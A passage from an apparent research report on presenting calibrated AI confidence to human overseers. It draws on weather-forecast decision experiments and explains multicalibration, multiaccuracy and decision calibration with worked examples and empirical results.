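Laboratory experiments also support calibration feedback. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and found that calibration feedback improved their calibration. In Önkal and Muradoğlu's experiment, 68 business students in Turkey predicted the prices of 34 shares every week for four weeks. Calibration improved even among those who learned only the results, but overall skill improved only in the groups that received more detailed feedback.

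Some of that improvement was luck. The typical calibration score, where lower is better, fell from 0.078 to 0.029 with detailed feedback and from 0.061 to 0.035 with results alone. But a hypothetical forecaster who gave every outcome the same probability, and so learned nothing, would also have improved, from 0.079 to 0.057, because price changes happened to be more evenly spread in the last week.

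Forecasters who can judge probabilities well may still publish different ones. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, surveyed 689 National Weather Service forecasters. About half said they were affected by how they thought the public interpreted the numbers. Some moved their forecasts towards a definite yes or no, and others towards the long-run average for the place and season. Some forecasters were also confused about what the probabilities meant.

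### Do people make better decisions with a probability?

Much of the evidence comes from a computer game about icy roads. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, ran several versions of it with students at the University of Washington. Each player manages a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Every night the player sees a forecast of the lowest temperature and can spend $1,000 of play money on salt. A player who doesn't salt pays $6,000 if the temperature drops to freezing. Salting is therefore worthwhile when the chance of freezing is above about 17% (1,000 ÷ 6,000). Players who managed their budget well earned a few real dollars.

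In the first experiment, 304 students played for 120 nights. Some saw only a temperature, such as 35°F. Others also saw a percentage ("20% chance" of freezing), a count ("20 out of 100 days like this") or a recommendation from a computer program that applied the 17% rule. LeClerc generated the actual temperatures to match the stated probabilities, so the numbers were calibrated.

To remove the effect of luck, LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost and compared it with the best possible choice. The results below are for students who started with the more accurate forecasts. The last two columns cover only nights when the decision was close, with a chance of freezing between 10% and 23%.

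| Shown with the temperature | Average loss per night | Trust (1 to 5) | Salted when they shouldn't have | Didn't salt when they should have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.1 | 30% | 51% |
| Recommendation | $293 | 2.2 | 22% | 51% |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.6 | 10% | 65% |
| Count | $205 | 2.8 | 21% | 54% |

Players who saw a probability in either form lost at least $100 a night less than those who saw only the temperature, and they trusted the forecasts more. Players who received recommendations did not do significantly better than those who saw only the temperature, although following every recommendation would have produced the best possible result. On average, they stopped following the program after three nights.

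Probabilities did not help much with close decisions. Players who saw them salted needlessly less often but more often failed to salt when they should have. Most of their advantage must have come from colder nights, when mistakes were more expensive. At a 20% chance of freezing, not salting has an expected cost of $1,200, only $200 more than salting. At 45%, the expected cost is $2,700, which is $1,700 more than salting.

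The result most relevant to AI comes from a change LeClerc made halfway through the game. The temperature forecasts stayed the same, but the actual temperatures varied twice as much around them, so a forecast of 35°F carried a higher chance of freezing than before. LeClerc compared nights on which salting was the right choice in both halves. Players given a probability salted on 64% of these nights when the forecasts were good and on 72% when they were poor. The rate for players without one fell from 63% to 58%, so they took fewer precautions when they needed more. An overseer faces a similar problem when an AI gives the same answer in two kinds of case but is much less reliable in one of them.

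The benefit depended on which forecasts students saw first. For those who began with the poor forecasts, seeing a probability made no significant difference. When they later saw the accurate forecasts, they also trusted them less, giving an average rating of 2.4, compared with 2.9 among students who saw the accurate forecasts first. If the same happens with AI, a display that accurately shows a system's reliability may do little for overseers whose first weeks with the system went badly.

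Even players who used the probabilities rarely knew when to act on them. When LeClerc asked about strategy afterwards, only 2 of the 155 students who had seen a probability mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Those who described a cut-off started salting, on average, at about 31% if they saw percentages and about 27 days in 100 if they saw counts, when they should have started at 17%. People given a calibrated probability still need to work out how likely an event has to be before they act.

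### Percentages and counts

The road-salting game compared percentages with counts, which is nearly the same choice as whether an AI display should show "90%" or "180 of 200 similar cases". Players who saw counts lost slightly less money and reported slightly more trust than those who saw percentages, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a later version with 178 students, everyone who saw a probability also received a recommendation, and players who saw percentages did slightly better than those who saw counts.

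The wording may have affected how cautious people were. In the close decisions, the two groups had the same average error rate, but players given counts salted more often, whether or not they should have. This could be chance, although it fits the earlier finding that counts can make a risk feel bigger without helping people judge it.

*Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) reviews other experiments and draws a similar conclusion. In much of the research favouring counts, people had to compare several risks. When people make one decision from one number, percentages and counts help equally. In three road-salting experiments of her own, Grounds found that more numerate people made better decisions overall, but showing probabilities did not seriously harm any group.

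LeClerc's explanation is that people already know forecasters have seen thousands of similar nights, so they may read "20% chance" as "20 out of 100 days like this". If so, the result may not apply to a new AI system, because a nurse or a claims handler may not know that "90%" refers to a record of past cases, and a count would at least make that clear.

### False alarms and trust

When Hurricane Ike approached the American Gulf Coast in 2008, 40% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed home. One possible reason is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms. Evidence from real storms is mixed. LeClerc cites an analysis of past hurricanes suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again the next time.

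LeClerc tested the effect with 388 students in a 60-night version of the game. The penalty was now $5,000, so salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached 20%. Almost all the players received recommendations, and the probability at which the program began recommending salt varied by group. A higher threshold meant fewer false alarms but more freezing nights without a warning. Half the players who received recommendations also saw the chance of freezing, and the trust ratings below combine both halves.

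| Program recommends salt from | Recommendations to salt in 60 nights | False alarms | Trust (1 to 6) | Expected cost per night of always following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 2.3 | $963 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2.6 | $920 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 2.7 | $963 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 2.8 | $1,138 |

In a questionnaire, players gave the highest trust ratings to the program with the worst advice of the four. It raised few false alarms but also failed to warn them on many nights when they should have salted. Yet players agreed with this program's advice no more often than players who never saw it.

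Showing the percentage worked better than reducing false alarms. Among players whose program used the correct 20% rule, also seeing the percentage cut the average expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night and made them follow the advice more often. Their trust ratings also rose, but the increase could be due to chance. Moving the rule from 20% to 30% without showing percentages had no significant effect on decisions, trust or compliance. This is weak evidence against the cry wolf effect, since the change reduced the share of false alarms only from 64% to 60%. The experiment later appeared in a journal as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015).

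*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a separate study of a similar game, also found that probabilities were more effective than firm recommendations at persuading people to act. It attributes this to the false certainty of firm recommendations, which makes each false alarm look like a failure. People can much more easily forgive a 20% forecast when the event doesn't happen.

Explaining a recommendation does not seem to be a good substitute for showing the probability. LeClerc gave some players the arithmetic behind the 17% rule and others a plain explanation of why following it would give better results in the long run. Neither explanation improved their decisions or their trust, and *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* also found little benefit from explanations.

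It is less clear whether people should receive a recommendation as well as a probability. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* concludes that combining them provides most of the benefits of both. LeClerc also favours the combination, but the experiment that tested it had no group that received probabilities alone. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) had earlier reported in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* that adding recommendations to probabilities brought no improvement.

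### When two forecasts disagree

Agencies often worry that people will lose trust if different forecasters contradict each other. Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) tested this in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions* with 349 students who had to advise schools whether to close for snow. In each of 24 rounds, they saw two snowfall forecasts from different providers. They lost 2 points whenever they advised closing, and 6 points if they advised staying open and at least six inches fell.

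Inaccurate forecasts damaged the students' trust far more than disagreement between forecasters did. On a six-point scale, their trust in a forecaster averaged 3.5 after an accurate forecast and 2.4 after an inaccurate one. Disagreement had no significant effect overall. When a forecaster was wrong, students trusted it slightly more if the other forecaster had disagreed with it, perhaps because the disagreement had warned them that the outcome was uncertain.

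Su and colleagues conclude that disagreement makes people feel less certain and so act more cautiously. Caution was sensible in this game because closing was worthwhile whenever the chance of at least six inches was above one in three, and that much fell in half of the rounds with conflicting forecasts. It would be a bad response where unnecessary caution does a lot of harm. Disagreement between forecasts is also much vaguer than a probability, because it shows that something is uncertain but not how uncertain.

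### What people think "30% chance of rain" means

A calibrated number can still mislead people who don't know what it refers to. In 2005 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people to choose between three meanings of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow: rain for 30% of the time, in 30% of the region, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Researchers usually treat the last as correct. *Not as gloomy as we thought* reports that between 50% and 80% of people chose a wrong answer across this and similar studies. In one American survey of 1,337 people, about three in ten thought the number described how long it would rain, and two in ten how much of the area would get wet.

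These mistakes can affect decisions. Someone who thinks "30%" means it will rain for 30% of the day believes rain is certain. *Not as gloomy as we thought* gives the example of a farmer who puts off a harvest because of a 20% chance of rain and loses part of the crop.

The official definition is also complicated, and its details vary by agency. Forecasters run many simulations of tomorrow's weather with slightly different starting conditions, and the probability comes mainly from the share in which it rains. The National Weather Service also considers how much of the area the rain will cover. If its forecasters are certain that rain will fall on exactly 30% of the area, a "30% chance of rain" correctly means rain over 30% of the area.

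*Not as gloomy as we thought* argues that earlier studies made the public look more confused than it is. The correct answer in those studies, "30% of the days like tomorrow", is awkwardly worded, so people may reject it even if they have roughly the right idea. A 2008 survey that asked the same people two versions of the question had already shown signs of this. In one version 29% chose the correct answer and in the other 19% did, but only 7% chose it both times. The newer paper reports that people were more likely to think an interpretation was correct if they found it easy to understand and imagine. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with one about rain "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", more people chose it.

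This may overstate how many people understand. In a pilot study with 121 people, 29% thought the new phrase referred to a number of forecasters, which is another common misreading of rain probabilities, so some of those who chose the new answer may have been right by accident. But the old studies have the opposite problem, so the true level of understanding is probably somewhere in between.

Both sets of findings suggest that a display should name its reference class, the set of cases it counts, in words that people can easily picture. "Days like tomorrow" names one but leaves people to guess what makes two days alike, and "similar cases" has the same weakness. A bare percentage next to an AI's output is even easier to misread. If a program summarises a medical record and displays "90%", a doctor could think that 90% of the sentences are correct, when it means that nine in ten such summaries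 contain no errors.

Saying exactly what the probability refers to matters just as much. In the road-salting game, players shown percentages did about as well as players shown counts, even though only the counts mentioned "days like this". Both kinds of forecast stated the event precisely, as a temperature of 32°F or less that night, which is much harder to misunderstand than "rain tomorrow".

### How overseers differ from forecast users

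Someone who decides whether to salt a road finds out the next morning whether the temperature fell below freezing, regardless of their decision. Many overseers get slower and less complete feedback. A doctor who accepts an AI's advice not to take a biopsy may wait years to learn whether that was right. The AI's developers have the same difficulty because, while a weather station records rain automatically, someone usually has to investigate a claim or examine a patient before the developers can add the case to the AI's track record.

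Fast feedback alone does not teach people everything they need to know. Students in the road-salting game saw the result after each of 120 nights, yet those who described a cut-off still set it too high. Overseers with less feedback will probably need more help deciding when a given level of reliability is good enough.

People who use weather forecasts also rarely have a good prediction of their own. The road-salting players had no other way to estimate the night's temperature, so a higher chance of freezing was always a stronger reason to salt, and the probability at which they should salt depended only on the costs. A radiologist who reads a scan alongside an AI has their own opinion about the scan, so the right response to the AI's probability also depends on how accurate the radiologist is. The weather experiments show only that people can respond sensibly to a calibrated probability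 when they don't have to weigh it against their own judgement.

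## How can an AI's confidence be made accurate within every subgroup?

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence, and 800 are right. By the usual test, its confidence is calibrated. But the cases come from two groups, and the AI is right much more often in one than in the other.

| | Cases | Right | Share right | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 540 | 90% | 80% |
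| Group B | 400 | 260 | 65% | 80% |
| Both | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 80% |

The AI is underconfident in group A and overconfident in group B, and the two errors cancel out in the total. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of calibration, since overestimates in one part of a population can offset underestimates in another.

As in the earlier example of ordinary and unusual cases, the overall figure doesn't show when to override the AI. An overseer who is right in 75% of cases in each group gets 840 right answers by deciding the group B cases and following the AI on the rest, but only 800 by always following the AI.

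The obvious fix is to display 90% in group A and 65% in group B. This also lowers (improves) the Brier score, the squared-error measure that weather forecasters use. When the AI displays 80% for both groups, each right answer adds 0.2² = 0.04 and each wrong one adds 0.8² = 0.64, for an average of 0.160. With the corrected confidences, the average is 0.09 in group A and 0.2275 in group B. Weighted by each group's share of the answers, the overall average is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.2275 = 0.145.

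Real gaps between groups can be larger than this. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) cites a study of three commercial face recognition systems. All three were roughly 90% accurate at identifying gender on a popular benchmark, but accuracy was as much as 34 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

When two groups don't overlap, correcting the AI's confidence takes one subtraction per group. Overlapping groups are harder. A letter can be handwritten, in a foreign language and from a new customer, and the AI's accuracy may differ across those groups, but the overseer still needs one confidence figure for the letter.

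### The definition

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration to prevent a kind of discrimination. They imagine a lender whose software predicts the same low probability of repayment for everyone in a disadvantaged community, because people there seldom repay loans. The predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole, but creditworthy people who live there can't get a loan. To protect them, the predictions also have to be accurate in smaller groups within the community.

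The definition has three ingredients besides the predictions themselves: a collection *C* of groups, an error tolerance *α*, and a minimum group size *γ*, so that every group contains at least a share *γ* of all cases. Write *xᵢ* for the prediction on case *i* and *pᵢ\** for the true probability. For a group *S*, let *Sᵥ* be the cases in *S* that receive the prediction *v*. The predictor is *α*-calibrated on *S* if, for every *v*,

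| average of (*xᵢ* − *pᵢ\**) over *Sᵥ* | ≤ *α*,

after leaving out at most a share *α* of the group. That exception is there because some scores are so rare within a group that nobody could check them. The predictor is *α*-multicalibrated on *C* if it is *α*-calibrated on every group in *C*.

In the opening example, the 80% score is off by 0.10 in group A and 0.15 in group B. The score passes with no error if *C* contains only "all cases", but fails at a tolerance of 0.05 if *C* contains A and B.

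The groups can overlap, and any property that a program can compute from the data on a case can define one, not just legally protected traits such as race or sex. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest, for example, using every group defined by the values of four attributes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, that makes 77,520 groups, although many would fall below the minimum size.

### Find an error, shift the scores, repeat

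The algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose is simple in outline.

1. Start with any set of scores. Their version starts with 50% for every case, but the AI's own scores also work.
2. Divide the scale into narrow bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on.
3. For each group and each bin, take the group's cases with scores in that bin. Compare their average score with how often the outcome occurred. Skip sets that are too small to judge.
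4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of every case in the set, keeping all scores between 0% and 100%.
5. Go on until a complete pass through the groups and bins finds nothing to correct. Then give all cases in a bin the bin's average score.

When groups overlap, a correction for one can upset another, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. The proof that it does relies on squared error. Take a set of *n* cases whose true average is higher than their average score by *δ*. Adding *δ* to each score lowers the total squared error by

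Σ(*pᵢ\** − *xᵢ*)² − Σ(*pᵢ\** − *xᵢ* − *δ*)² = 2*δ* × *nδ* − *nδ*² = *nδ*².

The same calculation works with actual outcomes in place of true probabilities. In the opening example, the correction removes 600 × 0.10² = 6 in group A and 400 × 0.15² = 9 in group B, lowering the total from 160 to 145.

Because the algorithm ignores small errors and small sets, every correction removes at least a certain amount of squared error. The total can't fall below zero, so the algorithm must eventually stop. It makes at most a constant times 1/(*α*³*λγ*) corrections, where *λ* is the width of a bin. With a tolerance *α* of 0.1, a bin width of 0.1 and a smallest group *γ* of 5%, the worst-case limit is 200,000 times the constant.

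Each correction reduces squared error, so the method should not make predictions less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any predictor has a multicalibrated version whose average squared error is less than 6*α* higher. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the method makes the model more complex, because every correction adds a rule.

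Computing time can also be a problem. Checking 20 groups is quick, but checking millions is not. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that finding a shortcut is in general as hard as agnostic learning, which is known to be very difficult.

### An example with overlapping groups

Suppose an AI sorts incoming letters by department and reports 80% confidence in its choice for 1,000 of them. Of these, 300 are handwritten and 300 are in a foreign language, including 100 that are both.

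| Letters | Number | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither handwritten nor foreign | 500 | 470 | 94% |
| Handwritten only | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Foreign only | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Both | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The designer lists three groups: handwritten letters, foreign-language letters and all letters. The algorithm makes five corrections.

| | Group checked | Current score | Letters | Right | New score | Fall in squared error |
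|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Handwritten | 80% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 12.0 |
| 2 | Foreign | 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 0.5 |
| 3 | Foreign | 60% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 9.0 |
| 4 | All | 80% | 500 | 470 | 94% | 9.8 |
| 5 | All | 60% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 4.5 |

A second pass finds nothing wrong. The total squared error fell at every step, from 160 to 124.2, even though the first correction made some scores worse. For example, letters that are handwritten but not foreign should score 75%. They started at 80%, dropped to 60% along with the other handwritten letters, and reached 75% only with the last correction.

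Letters that are both handwritten and foreign ended up with their own score, 30%, although nobody had listed them as a group. The first correction had moved handwritten letters to a different score, so the algorithm could separate them from the other foreign letters when it reached that group.

The corrections must also work on new letters. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) notes that the published algorithm leaves out how to do this, and its solution is to store the corrections as a list and apply them one at a time. The order matters. Rule 1 moves a new letter that is both handwritten and foreign from 80% to 60%, and rule 3 then moves it to 30%. If rule 2 came first, it would move the letter to 75%, where it would stay because no other rule applies.

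### Multiaccuracy

Kim and colleagues studied a weaker property, multiaccuracy, which requires only that the average score in each group match the share of right answers. It does not look at each score separately. Formally, for every test *c* in the collection,

E[*c*(*x*) × (*f*(*x*) − *y*(*x*))] ≤ *α*,

where *f*(*x*) is the score and *y*(*x*) is the result, 1 or 0. For a group, *c*(*x*) is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. A second test with −1 in place of 1 catches errors in the other direction.

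Suppose the AI gives 90% confidence to half of the 400 cases in group B and 40% to the other half, but is right in 65% of both halves. Its average confidence is also 65%, so it is multiaccurate. An overseer who is right in 75% of cases would follow the AI at 90% and override it at 40%, but would do better to override it every time. Multiaccuracy can therefore help a manager decide whether to use the AI for a kind of case, but it doesn't help an overseer choose which of those cases to hand over to the AI.

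It can also limit how often the AI is wrong within a group. If the collection contains a test that nearly reproduces the right answers in a group, the error rate there is at most 2(*α* + *τ*)/*γ*, where *τ* measures how far the test is from the right answers and *γ* is the group's share of all cases. If *α* + *τ* = 0.01, the limit is 20% for a group with a tenth of the cases and 40% for a group half that size, so it soon becomes too high to be useful as groups get smaller.

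Kim and colleagues correct an AI's scores without a list of groups. They train a simple program to look for patterns in the AI's errors, correct the scores wherever it finds one, and repeat. In their experiments, this improved accuracy for minority groups even when the data did not record race or gender, as long as other features were correlated with them. The method needs only the AI's outputs and a fairly small set of checked cases, so a hospital or company could apply it to a system it had bought.

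### Decision calibration

Another approach starts from what people will do with the scores. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call a predictor decision calibrated if a person who calculates the expected cost of a decision rule from the predictions gets the cost that the rule really has. For every cost function *ℓ* and decision rule *δ* in a chosen set,

E[*ℓ*(*ŷ*, *δ*(*p̂*(*x*)))] = E[*ℓ*(*y*, *δ*(*p̂*(*x*)))],

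where *p̂*(*x*) is the prediction, *ŷ* is an imaginary outcome drawn from it and *y* is the real outcome. This makes two promises to someone whose costs are in the set. They can do no better with another rule from the set than by taking the predictions at face value, and they know in advance how much their mistakes will cost on average. The second promise is useful where outcomes arrive late or never, for example when a hospital loses touch with its patients.

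Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration of an AI's confidence is equivalent to decision calibration for one particular choice, in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or says "I don't know" and takes a fixed penalty. An overseer faces a similar choice when deciding whether to accept an answer or spend resources on a thorough check.

Suppose each wrong answer the overseer accepts adds 1 to the loss and each check adds 0.25. In the opening example, the 80% score implies a loss of 200 for accepting all 1,000 answers and 250 for checking them all. The overseer therefore accepts them all, and the loss is indeed 200. Accepting the answers in group A and checking those in group B would reduce the loss to 60 + 100 = 160. The promise still holds, because it covers rules that depend only on the score, and this rule also depends on the group. Zhao and colleagues say that such rules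 call for tools like multicalibration.

Decision calibration can be less strict in other ways. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) explains that it requires predictions to be right on average for each action people take, but not for each score. If overseers accept every answer scored above 75% and check the rest, the scores need only be right on average among the accepted answers and among the checked ones.

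Decision calibration helps most when there are many possible outcomes. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang and Wu, 2025) points out that the data and computing needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. But decision calibration requires the designer to anticipate how much each kind of error will matter to the people using the scores. Scores tuned for a cut-off of 75% carry no guarantee for an overseer whose cut-off is 90%.

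### Predicting whether the AI is correct

The original algorithm predicts outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay. An overseer wants to know whether the AI's answer is right, and the same mathematics applies if the labels are changed. The developer collects past cases with known answers, labels each case 1 if the AI's answer matched the known one and 0 if it didn't, and uses the AI's confidence as the starting score. With these labels, *pᵢ\** is the probability that the AI is correct on case *i*.

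The groups should be defined partly by the AI's own answer, such as "alarm" or "no alarm". Otherwise, the insurer's fraud detector could report 91% confidence on every household claim and count as calibrated, even though only 17% of its alarms are right. Nalisnick and colleagues note that the groups can also depend on the overseer, for example on how confident the overseer already is.

Calibration is easier when it targets only whether the AI's answer is right, because that is a single yes-or-no question however many options there are. If the letter-sorting AI chooses among 30 departments, a complete set of calibrated probabilities covers 30 numbers for each letter, and Zhao and colleagues explain that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of options.

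However, scoring only whether the AI is right gives the overseer less information when there are more than two possible answers. With two answers, a 17% chance that the AI is right means an 83% chance that the other answer is right. If the AI is sorting letters among 30 departments, a score of 30% suggests that a letter belongs in a different department but doesn't show which one. The labels for whether the AI was right also apply to only one version of it. After an update, a fraudulent claim is still fraudulent, but the new version may not spot it, so the developer has to run that version on the old cases and score it again.

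### How much data the correction needs

Measuring an accuracy of about 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 checked cases. Multicalibration requires that precision for each score level within each group. If a group's scores are spread evenly over ten bins, the group needs about 2,500 checked cases. If the group makes up 0.5% of all cases, a random sample would need about 500,000 cases to include that many. When groups overlap, they share cases, so the total does not grow in proportion to the number of groups.

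The theory shows a similar pattern. Leaving out constants, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues need

log(number of groups) / (*α*^5.5 × *γ*^1.5)

checked cases. Going from 20 groups to 77,520 less than quadruples this number. Halving the size of the smallest group nearly triples it, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45.

The algorithm needs more data partly because it uses the same cases repeatedly. Each correction changes which cases share a score, so later checks depend on earlier results, and the algorithm can start to fit chance patterns in the data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by revealing as little about the data as possible. The algorithm submits its current average prediction for a set of cases and receives a noisy correction only if that average is far off.

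*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) derives the minimum amount of data that any method needs. It measures error differently, by adding up a group's errors at each score, weighted by the share of all cases that are in that group and have that score, and taking the worst group. To keep this error within *ε*, ordinary calibration needs about 1/*ε*² cases and multicalibration about 1/*ε*³. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data for ordinary calibration and eight times as much for multicalibration. The original algorithm's guarantee translates to 1/*ε*⁷ cases, so halving the error under that guarantee takes 128 times as much data.

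However, if the list of groups is short and fixed, as it is in many practical uses, 1/*ε*² samples are enough for multicalibration too. A developer can sort cases by the exact combination of groups they belong to and use the average result for each combination. But ten groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, and each one needs data.

Two features of these results matter for a display. First, they weight each group's error by its share of the cases, so large errors in small groups count for little. In the opening example, the weighted error is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 for group A and 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 for group B, so the overall error is 0.06. A group with 1% of the cases and scores that are 20 points off would have a weighted error of only 0.002. Second, the only methods known to reach the best rate use randomness. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) describes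 one such predictor, which draws a fresh value at each query. An overseer who opened the same case twice could see 70% and then 80%, which would be hard to explain.

Because checked cases are expensive, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) explores whether a separate set of checked cases can be replaced by weak labels, which give only partial information about the right answer. On artificial data, each halving of the error in measuring multicalibration took four times as many cases.

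### Does the correction improve real models?

Some models may not need a separate correction for each subgroup. A large neural network trained to minimise squared error may already have made any simple adjustment for a group that would reduce that error. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* develops this idea mathematically. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, caution that such proofs assume an idealised form of training, and they test on real data whether the correction is needed.

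They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular datasets, two text datasets and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They compared the results with uncorrected models and with older methods such as isotonic regression, which adjusts all scores along the same rising curve regardless of group. The table gives the worst group's calibration error for four of their models, where 0.10 means that scores are off by roughly ten percentage points.

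| Model and task | Uncorrected | Original algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical visits | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes, medical visits | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

On tables of data, Hansen and colleagues found no significant benefit for simple neural networks, which were already well calibrated. Badly calibrated methods such as naive Bayes improved a lot, but isotonic regression often improved them nearly as much. On text and images, the original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, sometimes by half or more.

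Isotonic regression ignores groups, but if a model is overconfident by a similar amount everywhere, lowering all its scores corrects every group at once. The method cannot help in the opening example, where all 1,000 cases have the same score and the groups err in opposite directions. A developer can therefore try it first and then measure the error in each group, as Hansen and colleagues recommend.

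Correction can also do harm when data is scarce. Hansen and colleagues tried six kinds of model on the medical-visits dataset, which has only about 11,000 cases. The best version of the original algorithm gave identical results for all six, which suggests that it had erased whatever each model had learned. The neural network's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.5%, barely better than always predicting the more common outcome.

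Developers also have to decide how much training data to reserve for the correction. On a mortgage dataset, Hansen and colleagues found that the worst group's error was lowest when they reserved 40%. Accuracy was highest when they reserved 10%, about two percentage points above its level at 40%. Using the same data for training and the correction seldom helped and sometimes made the worst group's error much larger.

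*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer algorithm that has produced better results and that Meta uses on hundreds of models. It trains a set of small decision trees to predict the outcome from a case's features and the model's current score, then repeats this with the improved score. The trees find the badly calibrated groups, so nobody has to list them. The algorithm stops when another round would make predictions worse on held-out data.

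On 11 public datasets, this method reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average across a very large set of automatically generated groups, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm. On short lists of groups chosen in advance, the reductions were 54% for this method, 16% for isotonic regression and 36% for the original algorithm.

These figures seem to conflict with Hansen and colleagues' results because the two teams measured different things. Hansen and colleagues measured how far off the scores were, while Tax and colleagues measured how strong the evidence of an error was, which also depends on the amount of data. Tax and colleagues report that the same gap could be 2 or 20 on their scale, and their largest datasets had 3.2 million cases. A large percentage reduction on that scale can therefore be a small change in the number an overseer sees. Their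 starting model was also simple (logistic regression), so some of the improvement probably came from adding decision trees to it.

The results from Meta's live systems are stronger evidence, because the models there already used decision trees and a standard calibration method. The new version did significantly better in 24 of 27 live comparisons. On a second platform, it reduced calibration error for 86% of 120 models, and the typical model's error fell by about half. Log loss, a measure of overall prediction quality, improved by only 1.4% for the typical model. Correction can thus make confidence scores much more accurate, as a display for overseers requires, without making the predictions themselves much better. None of these tests measured how people used the scores.

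### Unlisted groups, single cases and changing populations

Multicalibration covers only the groups in the collection, so it can miss an overlap between them. Suppose the letter-sorting AI still gives 80% confidence to each of the same 1,000 letters, but is right on 180 of the 200 that are only handwritten, 180 of the 200 that are only foreign, 60 of the 100 that are both, and 380 of the other 500. It is then right on 80% of handwritten letters, 80% of foreign letters and 80% of all letters. The algorithm has nothing to correct, even though letters that are both handwritten and foreign get 80% confidence and the AI is right on only 60% of them.

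Adding that overlap to the list would fix it, but no list can be complete. Hansen and colleagues point out that for almost any imperfect predictor, someone can construct a group where it fails, such as the set of cases it got wrong. Nobody can recognise the members of that group in advance, so demanding accuracy there would be unreasonable. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require accuracy only for groups that a program could have identified from the data before the outcome was known. If the AI does badly on letters from one law firm and the data doesn't record the sender, correction won't reveal the problem.

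Calibration within subgroups doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in single cases either. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the common forms of calibration are averages and need not hold for any particular input. Group B's 65% would be correct whether the AI had a 65% chance of being right on every case or a 95% chance on half of them and 35% on the rest. Smaller groups bring the number closer to the individual case, but each has fewer past cases to learn from. Accuracy for every individual would require practically perfect predictions, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say are impossible to learn from a small sample.

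The guarantee also applies only to the population that supplied the checked cases. If group B grows from 400 to 800 of every 1,000 cases, the AI will be right in only 70% of cases overall (180 + 520), so the old 80% score will be wrong even on average. The corrected scores of 90% and 65% will still be accurate, because only the mix of groups has changed. But if the AI becomes less accurate within group B, for instance because a new type of document appears, the 65% score will be wrong too.

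*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) reports that multicalibrated predictors can adapt to new populations that are structurally related to the old one, but says the exact scope of this guarantee needs more study. In Meta's tests, calibration error for the worst-affected tenth of models rose by at least 8% in one period and by at least 26% in another. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and found that this was mostly because engineers had set up the data incorrectly, in some cases using training and test data from clearly different populations.

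Someone has to keep checking new cases to notice such a change. Measuring the AI's accuracy in group B to within ten percentage points takes about 90 checked cases from that group. If group B makes up 40% of the workload and the organisation checks one case in ten, the AI will have handled about 2,250 cases before the organisation has checked 90 from group B.

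## How should a subgroup's track record be put on the screen?

After a developer corrects an AI's confidence scores, a designer still has to turn each score into a sentence such as "right in 180 of 200 similar cases". That means deciding which past cases are similar, whether there are enough of them, what counts as right, and how long the figure stays true.

Suppose an AI looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a doctor decides whether to accept its answers. The hospital has checked 1,000 past answers and found that the AI was right for 95% of patients over 75 and for 70% of patients with diabetes. The next patient is 80 years old and has diabetes, so both figures apply, and they conflict.

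### The reference class problem

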